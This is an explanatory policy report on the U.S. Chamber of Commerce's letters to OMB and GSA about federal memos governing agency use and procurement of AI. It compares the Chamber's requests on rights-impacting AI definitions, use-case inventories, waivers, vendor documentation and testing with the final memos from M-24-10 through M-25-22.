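# The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's positions on OMB memos governing federal use of AI

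## OMB's AI memos and the Chamber of Commerce

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) is the White House office that prepares the president's budget and oversees the management of federal agencies. Since March 2024 it has also issued memos that set binding rules for how agencies use and buy artificial intelligence. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the largest business lobby in the United States, has tried to shape such rules in three letters. It wrote to OMB in December 2023 about the first draft memo and in April 2024 about AI purchasing. In April 2026 it wrote to the General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the government's buying, about a contract clause for AI vendors.

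### What an OMB memo can do

OMB reports directly to the president and, according to the Federal Privacy Council, helps agencies carry out his commitments and priorities. Its memos are instructions to those agencies. *OMB Memoranda*, a page on a federal website for chief information officers, describes them as guidance for carrying out a management priority or a legal requirement. OMB can write a memo quickly and easily rescind it with a new one, and some memos expire on a set date.

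OMB's AI memos are based partly on statute. Congress called for guidance on agency use of AI in the AI in Government Act of 2020 and again in the Advancing American AI Act of 2022. A new administration can rewrite the guidance without changing those laws.

OMB memos do not bind companies. OMB's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (M-24-10, 2024) states in a footnote that it applies only to what agencies themselves do with AI and "does not create rights or obligations for the public." It still affected vendors, because their agency customers had to meet its requirements. For example, an agency had to document where a system's data came from, and if it could not get the data, it had to obtain a sufficient description from the vendor. If it could not see the source code or the model, it had to test the system another way, such as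 by querying the service or sending the vendor test data and collecting the results. The agency should not use a system that failed the tests.

Brookings pointed out in *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* (2025) that binding a contractor typically takes a provision in the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the general rulebook for federal purchasing, or in an agency's own rules. OMB announced the formal publication of a FAR overhaul on June 25, 2026.

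OMB can also order agencies to put particular terms into their contracts, and the clearest case is M-26-04, OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025). It covers large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. Every new solicitation or order for such a model must include terms on two principles, "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality." The agency must request at least four things from the vendor:

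- an acceptable use policy;
- summary documents, or "cards," on the model, the system or the data;
- resources for users, such as tutorials;
- a channel for feedback on outputs that violate the principles.

Under the memo, agencies should also mark the relevant requirements as material to eligibility and payment, which supports ending the contract for default if the vendor refuses to correct a violation. The memo is addressed to agency heads, but vendors have to accept the terms to make the sale.

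Agencies often buy models through resellers, and OMB acknowledged that what they can learn then depends on the original developer's willingness to cooperate. It advised agencies to avoid, where practicable, demanding sensitive technical data such as model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. The memo does not cover AI that a contractor chooses to use for its own administrative work. GSA has written AI terms for its own purchasing. *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules* (Robles, 2026) reported that they would take effect on October 19, 2026.

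### From the first draft to the current memos

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on the safe, secure and trustworthy development and use of AI, on October 30, 2023. OMB published its draft memo two days later. OMB's *Request for Comments on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management* (2023) listed eight questions for the public, including one on how to incorporate the memo's requirements into contracts. Comments were due by December 5.

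OMB issued the final version, M-24-10, on March 28, 2024. Its purchasing guidance for agencies was limited to recommendations. A second memo, M-24-18, covered purchasing in full and required agencies to create or update their acquisition policies. It is dated September 24, 2024, and the White House announced its release on October 3 in *OMB Issues Guidance to Advance the Responsible Acquisition of AI in Government* (2024).

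President Trump revoked Biden's order at the start of his second term. On January 23, 2025, he signed Executive Order 14179, which began a review of the policies made under Biden's order. Brookings noted that the revocation did not affect what agencies had already done under the order. M-24-10 and M-24-18 therefore stayed in place for the time being.

OMB replaced M-24-10 with M-25-21 and M-24-18 with M-25-22 on April 3, 2025, according to its own list of memos. The White House presented the new memos as a way to "remove unnecessary bureaucratic restrictions," while Brookings found their continuity with the old ones more striking than the change.

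OMB issued M-26-04 on December 11, 2025. It implements a July 2025 executive order on "woke AI," complements M-25-22, and expires after two years unless OMB's director decides otherwise. None of the later memos on OMB's list, which runs through M-26-15 of June 24, 2026, mentions AI in its title, and OMB appears to have issued no AI memo since. The AI memos now in force are therefore M-25-21, M-25-22 and M-26-04.

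### How M-24-10 worked

In December 2023, the Chamber commented on the draft of M-24-10, which is no longer in force but whose successor keeps the same basic procedure. M-24-10 applied to almost the whole executive branch, including independent regulatory agencies. The memo covered machine learning of any complexity, but not software that only follows rules written by people. It did not cover AI in national security systems, and it exempted intelligence agencies from the risk practices described below.

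An agency first listed its AI uses in a *use case inventory*, which agencies compile at least once a year, submit to OMB and publish in part. The Defense Department reported only aggregate figures. From 2024 on, agencies also had to identify which uses were "rights-impacting" or "safety-impacting," and the rest of the procedure depended on those labels.

OMB defined *rights-impacting AI* as AI whose output serves as a principal basis for a decision or action about a specific individual or entity. The decision also had to have a legal, material, binding or similarly significant effect on one of the following:

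- civil rights, civil liberties or privacy;
- equal opportunities, for instance in housing, credit or employment;
- access to critical government resources or services.

OMB defined *safety-impacting AI* as AI that could significantly affect the safety of human life and well-being, the climate or environment, critical infrastructure, or strategic assets such as classified information. The AI could do so by directly triggering an action or by serving as a principal basis for an agency's decision.

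Because definitions like these leave room for argument, OMB added two lists of purposes that it presumed to be covered, with 14 entries each. The safety list included controlling electrical grids, moving vehicles autonomously and maintaining voting infrastructure. The rights list included facial identification by law enforcement, tenant screening, hiring decisions and the detection of benefits fraud. Medical diagnosis was on both. The lists also set a lower threshold than the definitions, since the AI needed only to "control or significantly influence" the outcome of a listed activity.

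An agency could rebut the presumption if its Chief AI Officer, a senior official whom every agency had to designate, determined that a particular system did not meet the definition. The officer had to base this decision on a documented risk assessment of the system in its specific context. The officer could not delegate the decision and had to report it to OMB within 30 days.

Any use that remained in either category had to meet nine *minimum practices*. Rights-impacting uses had to meet six more.

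| Minimum practice | What the agency had to do | Applied to |
|---|---|---|
| Impact assessment | Document the purpose and expected benefit, the risks, and the quality of the data | Both, before use |
| Real-world testing | Show, in conditions close to actual use, that the AI achieves its benefit and that safeguards sufficiently reduce the risks | Both, before use |
| Independent evaluation | Have reviewers who were not directly involved in development check the assessment and test results | Both, before use |
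| Ongoing monitoring | Watch for declining performance, changed effects and attacks on the system | Both, during use |
| Regular risk evaluation | Repeat human review and testing at least once a year and after significant changes | Both, during use |
| Mitigation of emerging risks | Reduce new risks, or stop using the AI if they stay too high | Both, during use |
| Human training | Teach operators to interpret the output and to resist automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily | Both, during use |
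| Human oversight | Identify decisions the AI may not make without a person, and provide a fail-safe where nobody can step in at once | Both, during use |
| Public notice | Describe the system in plain language in the inventory and notify people it is likely to affect | Both, during use |
| Equity assessment | Test for significant disparities between demographic groups and mitigate harmful ones | Rights-impacting, before use |
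| Consultation | Seek feedback from affected communities and use it in decisions about the AI | Rights-impacting, before use |
| Discrimination monitoring | Keep checking for discrimination after deployment | Rights-impacting, during use |
| Notice of adverse decisions | Tell individuals when use of the AI leads to a decision against them | Rights-impacting, during use |
| Human review and remedy | Give people a way to contest the outcome before a person, where practicable | Rights-impacting, during use |
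| Opt-out | Let people choose a human alternative, where practicable | Rights-impacting, during use |

OMB called these practices an initial baseline. It encouraged agencies to add others, including some from the *NIST AI Risk Management Framework*, the National Institute of Standards and Technology's voluntary guidance on managing AI risk.

Agencies had until December 1, 2024 to comply. An agency that could not do so for a given AI use had to stop using the AI until it complied, unless it obtained an extension or a waiver. It could ask OMB for a nonrenewable extension of up to a year by submitting a detailed justification and a plan for reaching compliance. Its Chief AI Officer could also grant a *waiver*, excusing a particular AI use from one or more of the minimum practices. A waiver required a written finding, based on a risk assessment, that meeting the requirement would either increase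 risks to safety or rights overall or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations."

The second ground for a waiver was broad, and the Chief AI Officer who judged it was also responsible for promoting AI within the agency. OMB had to approve extensions, but agencies only had to report waivers to it. Agencies also had to certify their waivers every year and, as far as the law allowed, publish a summary of each with its justification. Much of the outside pressure on a Chief AI Officer therefore had to come from people who read those summaries.

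The rights list included fraud detection, such as a tool that flags suspected fraud in a benefits program. An agency had to assess and test such a tool before using it, with information from the vendor if it could not inspect the model itself. It did not have to consult the people under investigation, though OMB suggested that civil society groups or academics might sometimes stand in for them. If the tool led to a denial of benefits, the agency had to offer human review where practicable and notify the claimant, though it could delay the notice during an active investigation. It did not have to offer an opt-out, because OMB exempted AI used solely against fraud. If the agency found a risk of unlawful discrimination that it could not adequately mitigate, it had to stop using the tool for decisions, to the extent the law allowed.

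### The Chamber and its Technology Engagement Center

The Chamber's letters on federal AI come from its technology policy arm, the Chamber Technology Engagement Center (C_TEC). Michael Richards, then a director of policy there, signed the comments that the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2023) sent to OMB on December 5, 2023, the last day of the comment period. C_TEC's work extends to every business sector, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Technology Engagement Center* page.

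Some Chamber members sell AI to federal agencies. For them, a minimum practice in the memos can mean producing another document, supporting another test, or waiting for the agency to finish its review before making a sale. Many more members use AI themselves. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce reports that almost 60 percent of small businesses say they use AI in their operations, more than double the share in 2023. The memos do not regulate that use, but Brookings expects some indirect effect on the private sector, since vendors rarely keep separate standards for public and private clients.

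Agencies can also use AI to make decisions about businesses. The definition of rights-impacting AI covered decisions about an "entity" as well as an individual, and the list of rights-impacting uses included allocating loans and choosing whom to audit. A company subject to such decisions has reason to want the safeguards that a vendor may find burdensome.

The Chamber had also written to OMB in March 2020, but U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *200313 Comments AI Regulatory Guidance OMB* (2020) concerned a different memo, which covered how agencies should regulate AI that the private sector develops, not how they should use AI themselves. OMB issued the final version as M-21-06 in November 2020.

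## The December 2023 letter on the draft memo for agency use of AI

### The dispute over time

On November 14, 2023, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2023) and nine other business associations asked for at least 60 more days to comment on the draft memo. They noted that OMB was also collecting comments on FedRAMP, the government's security approval program for cloud services, and that three federal purchasing rules were open for comment. They said companies needed to work out how all of these would fit together, partly over a holiday period.

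OMB did not extend the December 5 deadline. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce filed its comments that day and said it could offer only "limited feedback" in the time available. Two days later, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2023) complained to the leaders of the House Oversight Committee that the schedule made it "impossible" for stakeholders to assess the draft properly. It asked Congress to use its oversight powers to get stakeholders more time.

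OMB explained its refusal to extend the comment period in *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (March 2024), a response to comments that accompanied the final memo. It had received 208 submissions and considered the period sufficient because the comments were "numerous, varied, and detailed," including some from organizations that had asked for an extension.

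This reasoning is incomplete, since OMB could not see comments that people had no time to write. Still, the technology industry group TechNet co-signed the request for more time and then filed comments with worked examples by the deadline. The Chamber's letter is three pages long, and several of its requests include no example or proposed wording. A 60-day extension would have ended in early February, less than eight weeks before OMB issued the final memo.

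### Which uses count as rights-impacting

The Chamber mainly objected that the definition of rights-impacting AI "could capture non-high risk AI utilization." It wanted a risk-based approach so that agencies would spend their resources on the highest-risk systems. It warned that the government could otherwise hold back the modernization of its own technology. The Chamber did not separately object to the definition of safety-impacting AI or name a tool that the draft would wrongly cover.

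TechNet (2023) made the same objection and did give examples. It feared that the draft's reference to financial services would cover AI that sorts expenses for tax purposes, matches people with financial experts, or reads data from forms to save typing. It asked OMB to look at known or reasonably expected harms in each use instead of labeling a whole industry. It also wanted narrow opt-out rules, because vendors would have less reason to develop AI for the government if they had to supply a manual version too.

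The Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties nonprofit, wanted the opposite. CDT (2023) asked OMB to keep the draft's full list of presumed rights-impacting uses and add others, such as the surveillance of public housing tenants and AI that targets union organizing. It also doubted that officials could reliably sort AI by risk, citing a study in which graduate-level computer scientists judged poorly who was at risk from an AI system and why, and an inspector general's finding that NASA staff reported AI according to their own understanding of the term. This is a serious problem for the Chamber's approach, which depends on agencies recognizing high-risk uses.

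In its response, OMB acknowledged complaints that both definitions were broad enough to cover innocuous uses. It adjusted them, removed some presumed uses and added others. The final list includes monitoring tenants in public housing but not union organizing. OMB did not name the commenters, so a change that matches a request from the Chamber, TechNet or CDT may not have resulted from it.

OMB rejected two larger redesigns. Some commenters wanted an exhaustive list of covered uses, which OMB considered impossible because federal missions vary so widely and AI changes so quickly. Others wanted tiers of high, limited and low risk, similar to those in the European Union's AI Act. OMB found its own method more streamlined because it had already identified uses that met a presumptive "high-risk" threshold.

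That is a reasonable answer to the Chamber, since the memo imposed no minimum practices on AI outside the two categories. But within the rights-impacting category, the same practices applied to a tool that translates legally binding statements and to one that predicts whether a convict will reoffend. The Chamber's argument for matching effort to risk was stronger for this category, but the Chamber did not propose requirements that increased with risk.

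### The definitions before and after

The table compares OMB's draft with the final text that OMB issued in March 2024.

| Element | Draft | Final memo |
|---|---|---|
| Rights: role of the AI's output | "a basis" for a decision or action | "a principal basis" for a decision or action |
| Rights: subject of the decision | Not specified | "a specific individual or entity" |
| Rights: who is affected | An individual or community | That individual or entity |
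| Rights: kind of effect | "legal, material, or similarly significant" | "legal, material, binding, or similarly significant" |
| Rights: equal opportunities | Education, housing, credit, employment and other programs | The same, plus insurance |
| Rights: services | "critical resources or services" | "critical government resources or services," including the ability to apply for them |
| Safety: threshold | Potential to "meaningfully impact" safety | Output produces an action, or is "a principal basis" for a decision, with the potential to "significantly impact" safety |
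| Presumed uses: threshold | AI controls or "meaningfully" influences the outcome | AI controls or "significantly" influences the outcome |

A few of these changes, such as the addition of insurance, widened the definition of rights-impacting AI, but overall it became narrower. The definition of safety-impacting AI narrowed in much the same way, although the Chamber had not asked for that.

OMB's example of a text summarizer shows what the new wording changed. OMB noted that assessing and testing such a tool differ greatly depending on whether it summarizes news articles or reviews applications for veterans' benefits. A news summarizer for a press office falls outside both the draft and final wording, because nobody's rights depend on it. But if an agency used the tool to condense reports on local health needs before deciding where to open clinics, the summary could count under the draft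 as "a basis" for a decision that affects a community's access to healthcare. Under the final memo it would not count, because the decision does not concern a specific individual or entity. The narrower wording therefore excluded a use of the kind the Chamber had in mind.

The draft definition covers the summarizer if the agency uses it on veterans' applications. Under the final definition, the summary is a principal basis for the decision if caseworkers rely on it alone, but probably not if they also read the whole file. Even then, decisions on eligibility for critical government services are on the list of presumed uses, and a summary that omits a diagnosis could significantly influence such a decision. The agency would have to apply the minimum practices unless its Chief AI Officer documented why the tool did not meet the definition.

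A system that scores benefit claims is easier to classify. If caseworkers deny claims mainly because of low scores, both the draft and final definitions cover the system, and eligibility decisions are on both lists. An agency might argue that the score is only one factor and that a person always decides. That argument would have failed under the draft, which required only that the score be "a basis" for the decision. It could succeed under the final definition, but the system would still be presumed rights-impacting until the Chief AI Officer found otherwise.

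A weakness of the phrase "principal basis" is that an agency can maintain that its caseworkers decide independently even if they follow a score almost every time. OMB required agencies to train staff against this kind of reliance, but only for tools already in one of the two categories.

### The inventory of AI uses

The Chamber argued that posting all AI uses every year "may not be sustainable or practicable." It thought the postings would burden agencies without making the government's use of AI more transparent. It wanted more study of what agencies should report, and an inventory limited to high-risk uses.

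OMB could not drop the inventory because Congress required one in section 7225 of the Advancing American AI Act, which appears in the U.S. Code's *Agency Inventories and Artificial Intelligence Use Cases*. The act requires OMB's director to make agencies prepare an inventory of their AI use cases and maintain it "continuously" for five years. As TechNet pointed out, President Trump's Executive Order 13960 of December 2020 had already required agencies to prepare an inventory every year. According to CDT, the draft's exception for what is not "practicable" to publish also comes from the act.

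The Chamber was right that the early inventories worked badly. CDT cited a review of 220 agencies by Stanford Law scholars, who found that three out of four agencies potentially required to publish an inventory had not done so. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, also found incomplete entries in the agencies' inventories. But CDT drew a different conclusion from the Chamber and asked OMB for mandatory fields, quality checks and a single central inventory.

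Limiting the inventory to high-risk uses would also have made agencies' judgments harder to check. The public would see only the uses an agency had classified as high-risk, so nobody outside the agency could notice one it had wrongly left out. CDT wanted each entry to state whether the agency considered the use rights-impacting or safety-impacting, and why.

In the final memo, OMB kept the annual inventory of all uses, with exceptions for sensitive information. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) counted 3,611 uses reported by 56 agencies, up from 1,757 a year earlier. These counts undercut the claim that the inventory is impracticable, though they are little evidence of the entries' quality.

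### Waivers and company information

Like the final memo, the draft allowed waivers only when meeting a requirement would increase overall risk or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. The Chamber also wanted waivers to be available to protect organizations from the exposure of sensitive or protected information.

OMB did not add this ground for waivers, and it made waivers more public. CDT and other commenters had worried that Chief AI Officers would have too much discretion, and CDT had asked for a strong presumption against waivers. OMB did not adopt that presumption, but it added the yearly certification and the public summaries. Under the draft, a waiver lasted as long as the agency used the AI, with a new assessment only if conditions changed significantly.

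Several commenters feared that agencies would demand proprietary details about training data. OMB replied that an agency could rely on "sufficient descriptive information," which it interpreted to include detailed summaries. It refused to exempt vendors' data altogether because flawed training data affects how a system performs. The final memo also lets an agency test a system without seeing its source code, an option the draft did not state explicitly.

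These provisions address the Chamber's concern better than a waiver would have. Protecting a company's confidential data requires limits on what the agency collects and publishes. A waiver could have excused the agency from assessing or testing the system at all, and the people affected by its decisions would have borne the risk.

### Outside standards and existing rules

The Chamber asked OMB to align the memo with the NIST AI Risk Management Framework, but did not explain what this would change. In the draft, OMB had already encouraged agencies to add practices from the framework, and it kept that encouragement in the final memo, so the framework remained optional.

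The Chamber also warned that there were no technical or professional standards for auditing algorithms, and that weak standards might therefore miss the real problems. CDT agreed that no formal standard existed for algorithmic impact assessments, but it proposed that NIST help write one and did not treat the gap as a reason to narrow the memo. OMB promised to coordinate how agencies share templates and technical information on testing, which would help with consistency but is not a professional standard.

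The Chamber preferred an internationally accepted definition of AI, such as that of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), and wanted the definition to exclude technologies that are not AI. OMB kept the definition in the AI in Government Act of 2020 because it was writing the memo under that law. The draft had already met part of the Chamber's request by excluding software that only follows rules written by people.

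The Chamber also asked for alignment with the FAR and a public consultation on how to achieve it. OMB replied that the memo's provisions on purchasing were only recommendations and that a separate action would follow. At almost the same time, it requested comments on purchasing. The Chamber had also suggested that existing controls on government technology might already cover the risks of AI. OMB treated its practices as a supplement to existing law but allowed agencies to use their existing appeal procedures.

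### Feedback and timelines

The draft required agencies to consult groups affected by rights-impacting AI. If the feedback was negative, OMB wrote, agencies "must consider not deploying the AI or removing the AI from use." The Chamber asked the government to engage with all stakeholders to make sure such concerns had merit.

The final text comes close to this request. OMB clarified that negative feedback did not oblige an agency to stop using AI. The agency should assess the feedback and not use the AI if it concludes that the use would cause "more harm than good." Requiring agencies to judge the substance of a complaint is sensible, since a group may object to a useful system or fail to notice a harmful one. OMB left that judgment to the agency and gave vendors no specific role in it.

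The Chamber's claim that "no timelines are tied to" impact assessments, testing or independent evaluations was wrong as written. The draft required agencies to complete all three by August 1, 2024 for AI already in use, or stop using it. From that date, they also had to complete them before using any new AI in either category, and to repeat human review and testing at least once a year.

The Chamber may have meant that the draft did not limit how long each step could take. It worried that agencies would wait for one step to finish before they made a purchase, and the draft did nothing to prevent that. OMB did not add time limits. Many other commenters had called the August deadline too aggressive, and OMB moved it to December 1, which gave agencies more time but did not make individual reviews faster.

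### High-impact AI in M-25-21

In M-25-21, the successor to M-24-10, Vought (2025), in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, merged the two categories into one, called *high-impact AI*. Russell Vought, OMB's director, defined it as AI whose output is "a principal basis" for decisions or actions with a "legal, material, binding, or significant effect" on any of the following:

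- civil rights, civil liberties or privacy;
- access to education, housing, insurance, credit, employment and other programs;
- access to critical government resources or services;
- human health and safety;
- critical infrastructure or public safety;
- strategic assets or resources.

The larger change is in which uses are presumed to be covered. Under M-24-10, AI only had to "significantly influence" a listed activity. M-25-21 applies the presumption only when the AI is a principal basis for the decision. A claims-scoring system that largely determines who receives benefits is still high-impact, and Vought stated that human oversight does not rule out that designation. A tool that summarizes veterans' applications is no longer presumed to be covered if caseworkers also read the file.

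M-25-21 grants few of the Chamber's other requests in full.

| Chamber's request | Position under M-25-21 |
|---|---|
| Focus on high-risk uses | Largely met: a narrower presumption, and practices "proportionate to the anticipated risk" |
| Alignment with the NIST framework | Not met: the passage on additional practices no longer mentions it |
| Alignment with the FAR | Left to separate guidance on purchasing |
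| Inventory of high-risk uses only | Not met: agencies still list all uses every year, with the same exemptions for defense and intelligence |
| Waivers to protect sensitive information | Not met: the two grounds are unchanged |
| OECD-style definition of AI | Not met: the same statutory definition applies |
| Checks on negative feedback | Partly met: agencies must use feedback to inform decisions, but no test of its merit applies |
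| Timelines for each step | Not met: agencies had 365 days to comply overall |

Agencies must still test high-impact AI before deployment, complete an impact assessment with an independent review, monitor the system, train its operators and provide human oversight. They must also offer affected people a human review and an appeal when appropriate, and let users and the public submit feedback. Summaries of waivers remain public. Small, temporary pilots are exempt if the Chief AI Officer certifies them, but agencies must still follow these practices where practicable.

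M-25-21 drops the separate requirements to notify people of adverse decisions, offer an opt-out outside pilots, and test for disparities between demographic groups. The impact assessment must still address effects on civil rights and describe plans to reduce harms such as unlawful discrimination. The loss of notice also weakens the right to appeal, because a claimant who does not know that AI played a part in a decision has less reason to challenge it.

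How much M-25-21 protects people now depends heavily on how agencies interpret it. The memo presumes that pre-employment screening for federal jobs belongs in the category that requires extra risk management. Yet Alder (2026) reported in *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* that the Office of Personnel Management, which oversees federal hiring, concluded that AI that helps evaluate applicants likely falls outside that category. The two positions are compatible only if such tools are not a principal basis for the hiring decision.

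The Department of Homeland Security's new AI policy allows its chief AI officer to waive any requirement in the department's own directive, even for prohibited uses, according to *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* (Wilkinson, 2026). Experts have warned about this provision. However, M-25-21 still binds the department, so to waive one of OMB's minimum practices, the department must make a written finding on one of the two permitted grounds and report to OMB within 30 days.

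## The April 2024 letter on buying AI

### Ten questions and no draft

On March 29, 2024, one day after issuing M-24-10, OMB asked for advice on buying AI. It asked ten questions, with an April 29 deadline and an eight-page limit for responses, according to the Federal Register's *Request for Information* (2024). Four questions were about the AI market and six were about performance and risk.

OMB published no draft memo with the questions, so the Chamber could only suggest what OMB should write, whereas in 2023 it could object to a particular definition. This makes the Chamber's influence harder to trace, especially because some of the questions already included ideas that OMB was considering.

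Biden's executive order gave OMB 180 days from the release of M-24-10 to bring AI contracts into line with that memo. The resulting memo, M-24-18, is dated exactly 180 days after M-24-10. The Advancing American AI Act had already required OMB to address several topics, including privacy, civil rights, the ownership of government data and the security of training data.

The Chamber responded on the last day of the comment period and again complained that the period was short. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Comments AI Procurement OMB* (2024) has an entry for each of the ten questions, but two entries only refer to another answer.

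### Commercial purchasing and stated objectives

The Chamber argued that AI is a commercial technology and that agencies should use commercial purchasing procedures whenever possible. It pointed to FAR Part 12, which lets agencies buy commercial products through simpler procedures and on terms closer to those private customers get. This makes sense for a standard chatbot subscription, but less so when a vendor adapts a model to an agency's records, because ordinary commercial terms may not provide for impact assessments or tests on government data.

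For managing risk, the Chamber recommended existing standards:

- the NIST AI Risk Management Framework;
- ISO 42001, an international standard for AI management systems, and ISO 23894, which covers AI risk management;
- safety benchmarks from MLCommons, an industry consortium.

The Chamber considered the science of evaluating models too immature for the government to standardize one specific assessment, though OMB had actually asked whether to standardize how agencies compare building AI with buying or licensing it. The Chamber's caution was still reasonable, because a test designed for chatbots is of little use for evaluating a model that sorts claims. But without a common test, each vendor can present the benchmark on which its product does best.

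The Chamber also preferred a statement of objectives to a statement of work. A statement of work specifies the tasks in detail, while a statement of objectives describes the result the agency wants and leaves vendors to propose how to achieve it. For example, an agency could ask for shorter waits for benefits without more wrong decisions, instead of specifying a type of model. It would then have to measure the result carefully, since a vendor could reduce the average wait by speeding up simple claims while difficult ones took longer.

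Both M-24-18 and M-25-22 strongly encourage performance-based techniques such as statements of objectives, as the Chamber wanted. OMB might have done this without the Chamber's letter, since OMB's first question had already mentioned statements of objectives. Neither memo directs agencies to use FAR Part 12.

### Documentation and training data

The Chamber accepted that vendors should document four things:

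- how they intend the system to be used;
- known inappropriate uses;
- known risks;
- recommendations to deployers and users for managing those risks.

The Chamber opposed any request for specific training data or data sets. It argued that procurement officials could not work through them, that even a detailed review would not answer questions about a model's outputs, and that the data sets and weights are trade secrets and intellectual property. It said agencies should instead learn about the training data from vendors' disclosure documents or "AI Service Cards," which summarize a system, and that the amount of information should depend on the risk of the use.

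The volume of data is an obstacle with large language models, because developers train them on far more text than anyone could read. But developers may have trained a model for sorting claims on a much smaller set of case files, and an agency's statisticians could help procurement officials by sampling those files.

The Chamber went too far in dismissing training data as a guide to outputs. In its comments on the same request, the Center for Democracy & Technology (2024) gave the example of a privacy test in which the tester gives a model the first 50 tokens (words or parts of words) of a passage from its training data and measures how often the model reproduces the rest. The tester must know some of the training data, but the vendor could run the test and report the results, so the agency would not need the data itself.

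In its answer on documentation, the Center for Democracy & Technology mainly wanted test results from vendors, including separate results by factors such as race, gender and disability. It also wanted the input, output and score for each test case, and ideally an interface where agencies could try their own inputs before signing a contract. It did not ask vendors to hand over their training data sets. This approach would make it harder for vendors to rely on favorable examples and would give agencies direct evidence about outputs, which the Chamber said training data could not provide. But it asks much more of vendors than the Chamber's four kinds of documentation, none of which has to include a test result.

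The Future of Privacy Forum (2024), a nonprofit that works on data protection, took a position closer to the Chamber's. It pointed out that an agency may not know how a model was trained or where it performs poorly, while the developer may not have foreseen a sensitive government use. For AI hiring tools, it recommended disclosing intended and unintended uses, which are also on the Chamber's list, as well as how the developer trained the tool and whether anyone assessed it for discriminatory bias.

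The Chamber's concern about trade secrets is a good reason not to demand whole data sets, but a much weaker reason to withhold a description of them. A vendor can state where its data came from and which years it covers without giving competitors a copy. The Chamber seems to have accepted this, since it expected disclosure documents to contain details about training data. A harder problem is that many vendors build on another company's model, as the Future of Privacy Forum noted, and may not have the information an agency requests.

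### Testing, appeals and civil rights

The Chamber argued that vendors and agencies should each do the testing they know most about. Vendors should check that a model meets existing safety standards, since they know the standards and benchmarks for building models. Agencies should assess the intended use, since they know what they want to use the model for.

The Center for Democracy & Technology agreed that vendors are better placed to initially assess their training and test data. But it expected agencies to do much of the remaining evaluation, because a model's performance depends on the data it receives and on how people use the results. It recommended testing before the contract award, independent audits, and continued monitoring by the vendor after deployment. The Chamber did not say whether vendors or agencies should do the monitoring.

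The Federation of American Scientists found that agencies and vendors can also have difficulty determining when in a purchase they should assess risks and impacts. The Chamber's proposal covers who should do these assessments but not when they should take place.

The Chamber supported a process for people to appeal results they consider unfair. It argued that without one, the public could not protect its rights or come to trust the technology. It said appeals should go to the agency, not the vendor, and that the agency should protect the vendor's intellectual property during the process. Sending appeals to the agency is sensible because the agency makes the decision and can change it. But the agency may need the vendor's help to explain what went wrong, and the Chamber did not propose requiring the vendor to provide it.

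The Chamber said almost nothing about civil rights. OMB had asked how purchasing could advance equitable outcomes and reduce risks to privacy, civil rights and civil liberties. The Chamber only referred OMB to its answer on harmful and illegal content, which recommended using existing standards and engaging with stakeholders but did not mention discrimination or testing a model on different groups.

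### An example: sorting disability claims

Suppose an agency buys a model that sorts disability claims into likely approvals, likely denials and cases for medical review. Under the Chamber's proposal, the vendor documents the model's purpose, inappropriate uses and risks, and tests it against safety standards. The agency assesses whether the model suits disability claims. Claimants whose claims are denied appeal to the agency.

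Now suppose the vendor developed the model on typed records from large hospitals, while the agency's files include many scanned notes from small clinics. The model often misses diagnoses in those notes and puts the claims in the denial group. The vendor's tests do not reveal the problem because they contain few such notes. The agency will find it only by running the model on its own files. The Chamber's phrase for the agency's task, "assess the intended use and application," could mean running such a test or just reviewing documents.

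If the agency only reviews the documents, neither party has tested the model on the claims it will sort. The vendor can say that the model met the standards, and the agency can reply that it found no warning about scanned notes in the documents. A successful appeal corrects one claimant's decision but leaves the model unchanged. The agency may know too little about the training data to find the cause of the error, and privacy rules may prevent the vendor from seeing the files that would reveal it.

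The Chamber's division of duties therefore also needs a test of the model on the agency's own data and a contractual duty for the vendor to help when the model fails.

### Testing under M-24-18 and M-25-22

M-24-18, *Advancing the Responsible Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Young, 2024), set special rules for contracts involving rights-impacting or safety-impacting AI. The memo, issued by then OMB director Shalanda Young, required independent evaluations to use data that the agency had defined itself. This data should resemble real use as closely as possible and, where practicable, remain inaccessible to the vendor. The vendor had to give the agency enough access and time for testing, or the agency could have the vendor test the system and report the results in detail.

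In the disability example, a test on a representative sample of claims would probably have exposed the problem with scanned notes. If it did not, the agency could still rely on its contract. Young told agencies to require vendors, as far as practicable, to disclose serious AI incidents within 72 hours or in a timely manner based on their severity. She also recommended that agencies consider terms requiring vendors to correct unwanted behavior, for instance by retraining the model. For rights-impacting AI, agencies remained responsible for appeals, as the Chamber wanted, but their contracts had to specify any information they needed from vendors for their notice and appeal procedures.

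M-24-18 applied only briefly before OMB replaced it. Its rules for rights-impacting and safety-impacting AI applied from December 1, 2024. For other AI, it covered contracts from solicitations issued on or after March 23, 2025, 11 days before the replacement.

M-25-22, the current memo, covers contracts from solicitations issued since September 30, 2025, and options exercised since then to renew or extend older contracts. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025), it removed burdensome reporting requirements for agencies. But the memo, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Vought, 2025), kept most of the vendors' testing duties and extended them. Contracts for AI in general, not just those for the riskiest uses, must now provide for regular monitoring and evaluation where applicable. Agencies must also test proposed systems before the award, as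 far as practicable.

Other protections are weaker. M-25-22 has no rule on reporting AI incidents within 72 hours, and it only encourages agencies to require vendors to correct unacceptable behavior. It has no separate section on vendors' help with appeals, but contracts for high-impact AI must ensure compliance with the minimum practices in M-25-21, which include appeals. According to the National Law Review, agencies must pause or stop using high-impact AI that does not meet those practices.

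### Other requests compared with the memos

| Subject | Chamber's letter | M-24-18 | M-25-22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation | Four kinds of documentation, but no training data sets | For rights-impacting and safety-impacting AI, agencies had to consider eight categories of information, including the source and quality of training data | For high-impact AI, agencies should require enough description to complete the impact assessment |
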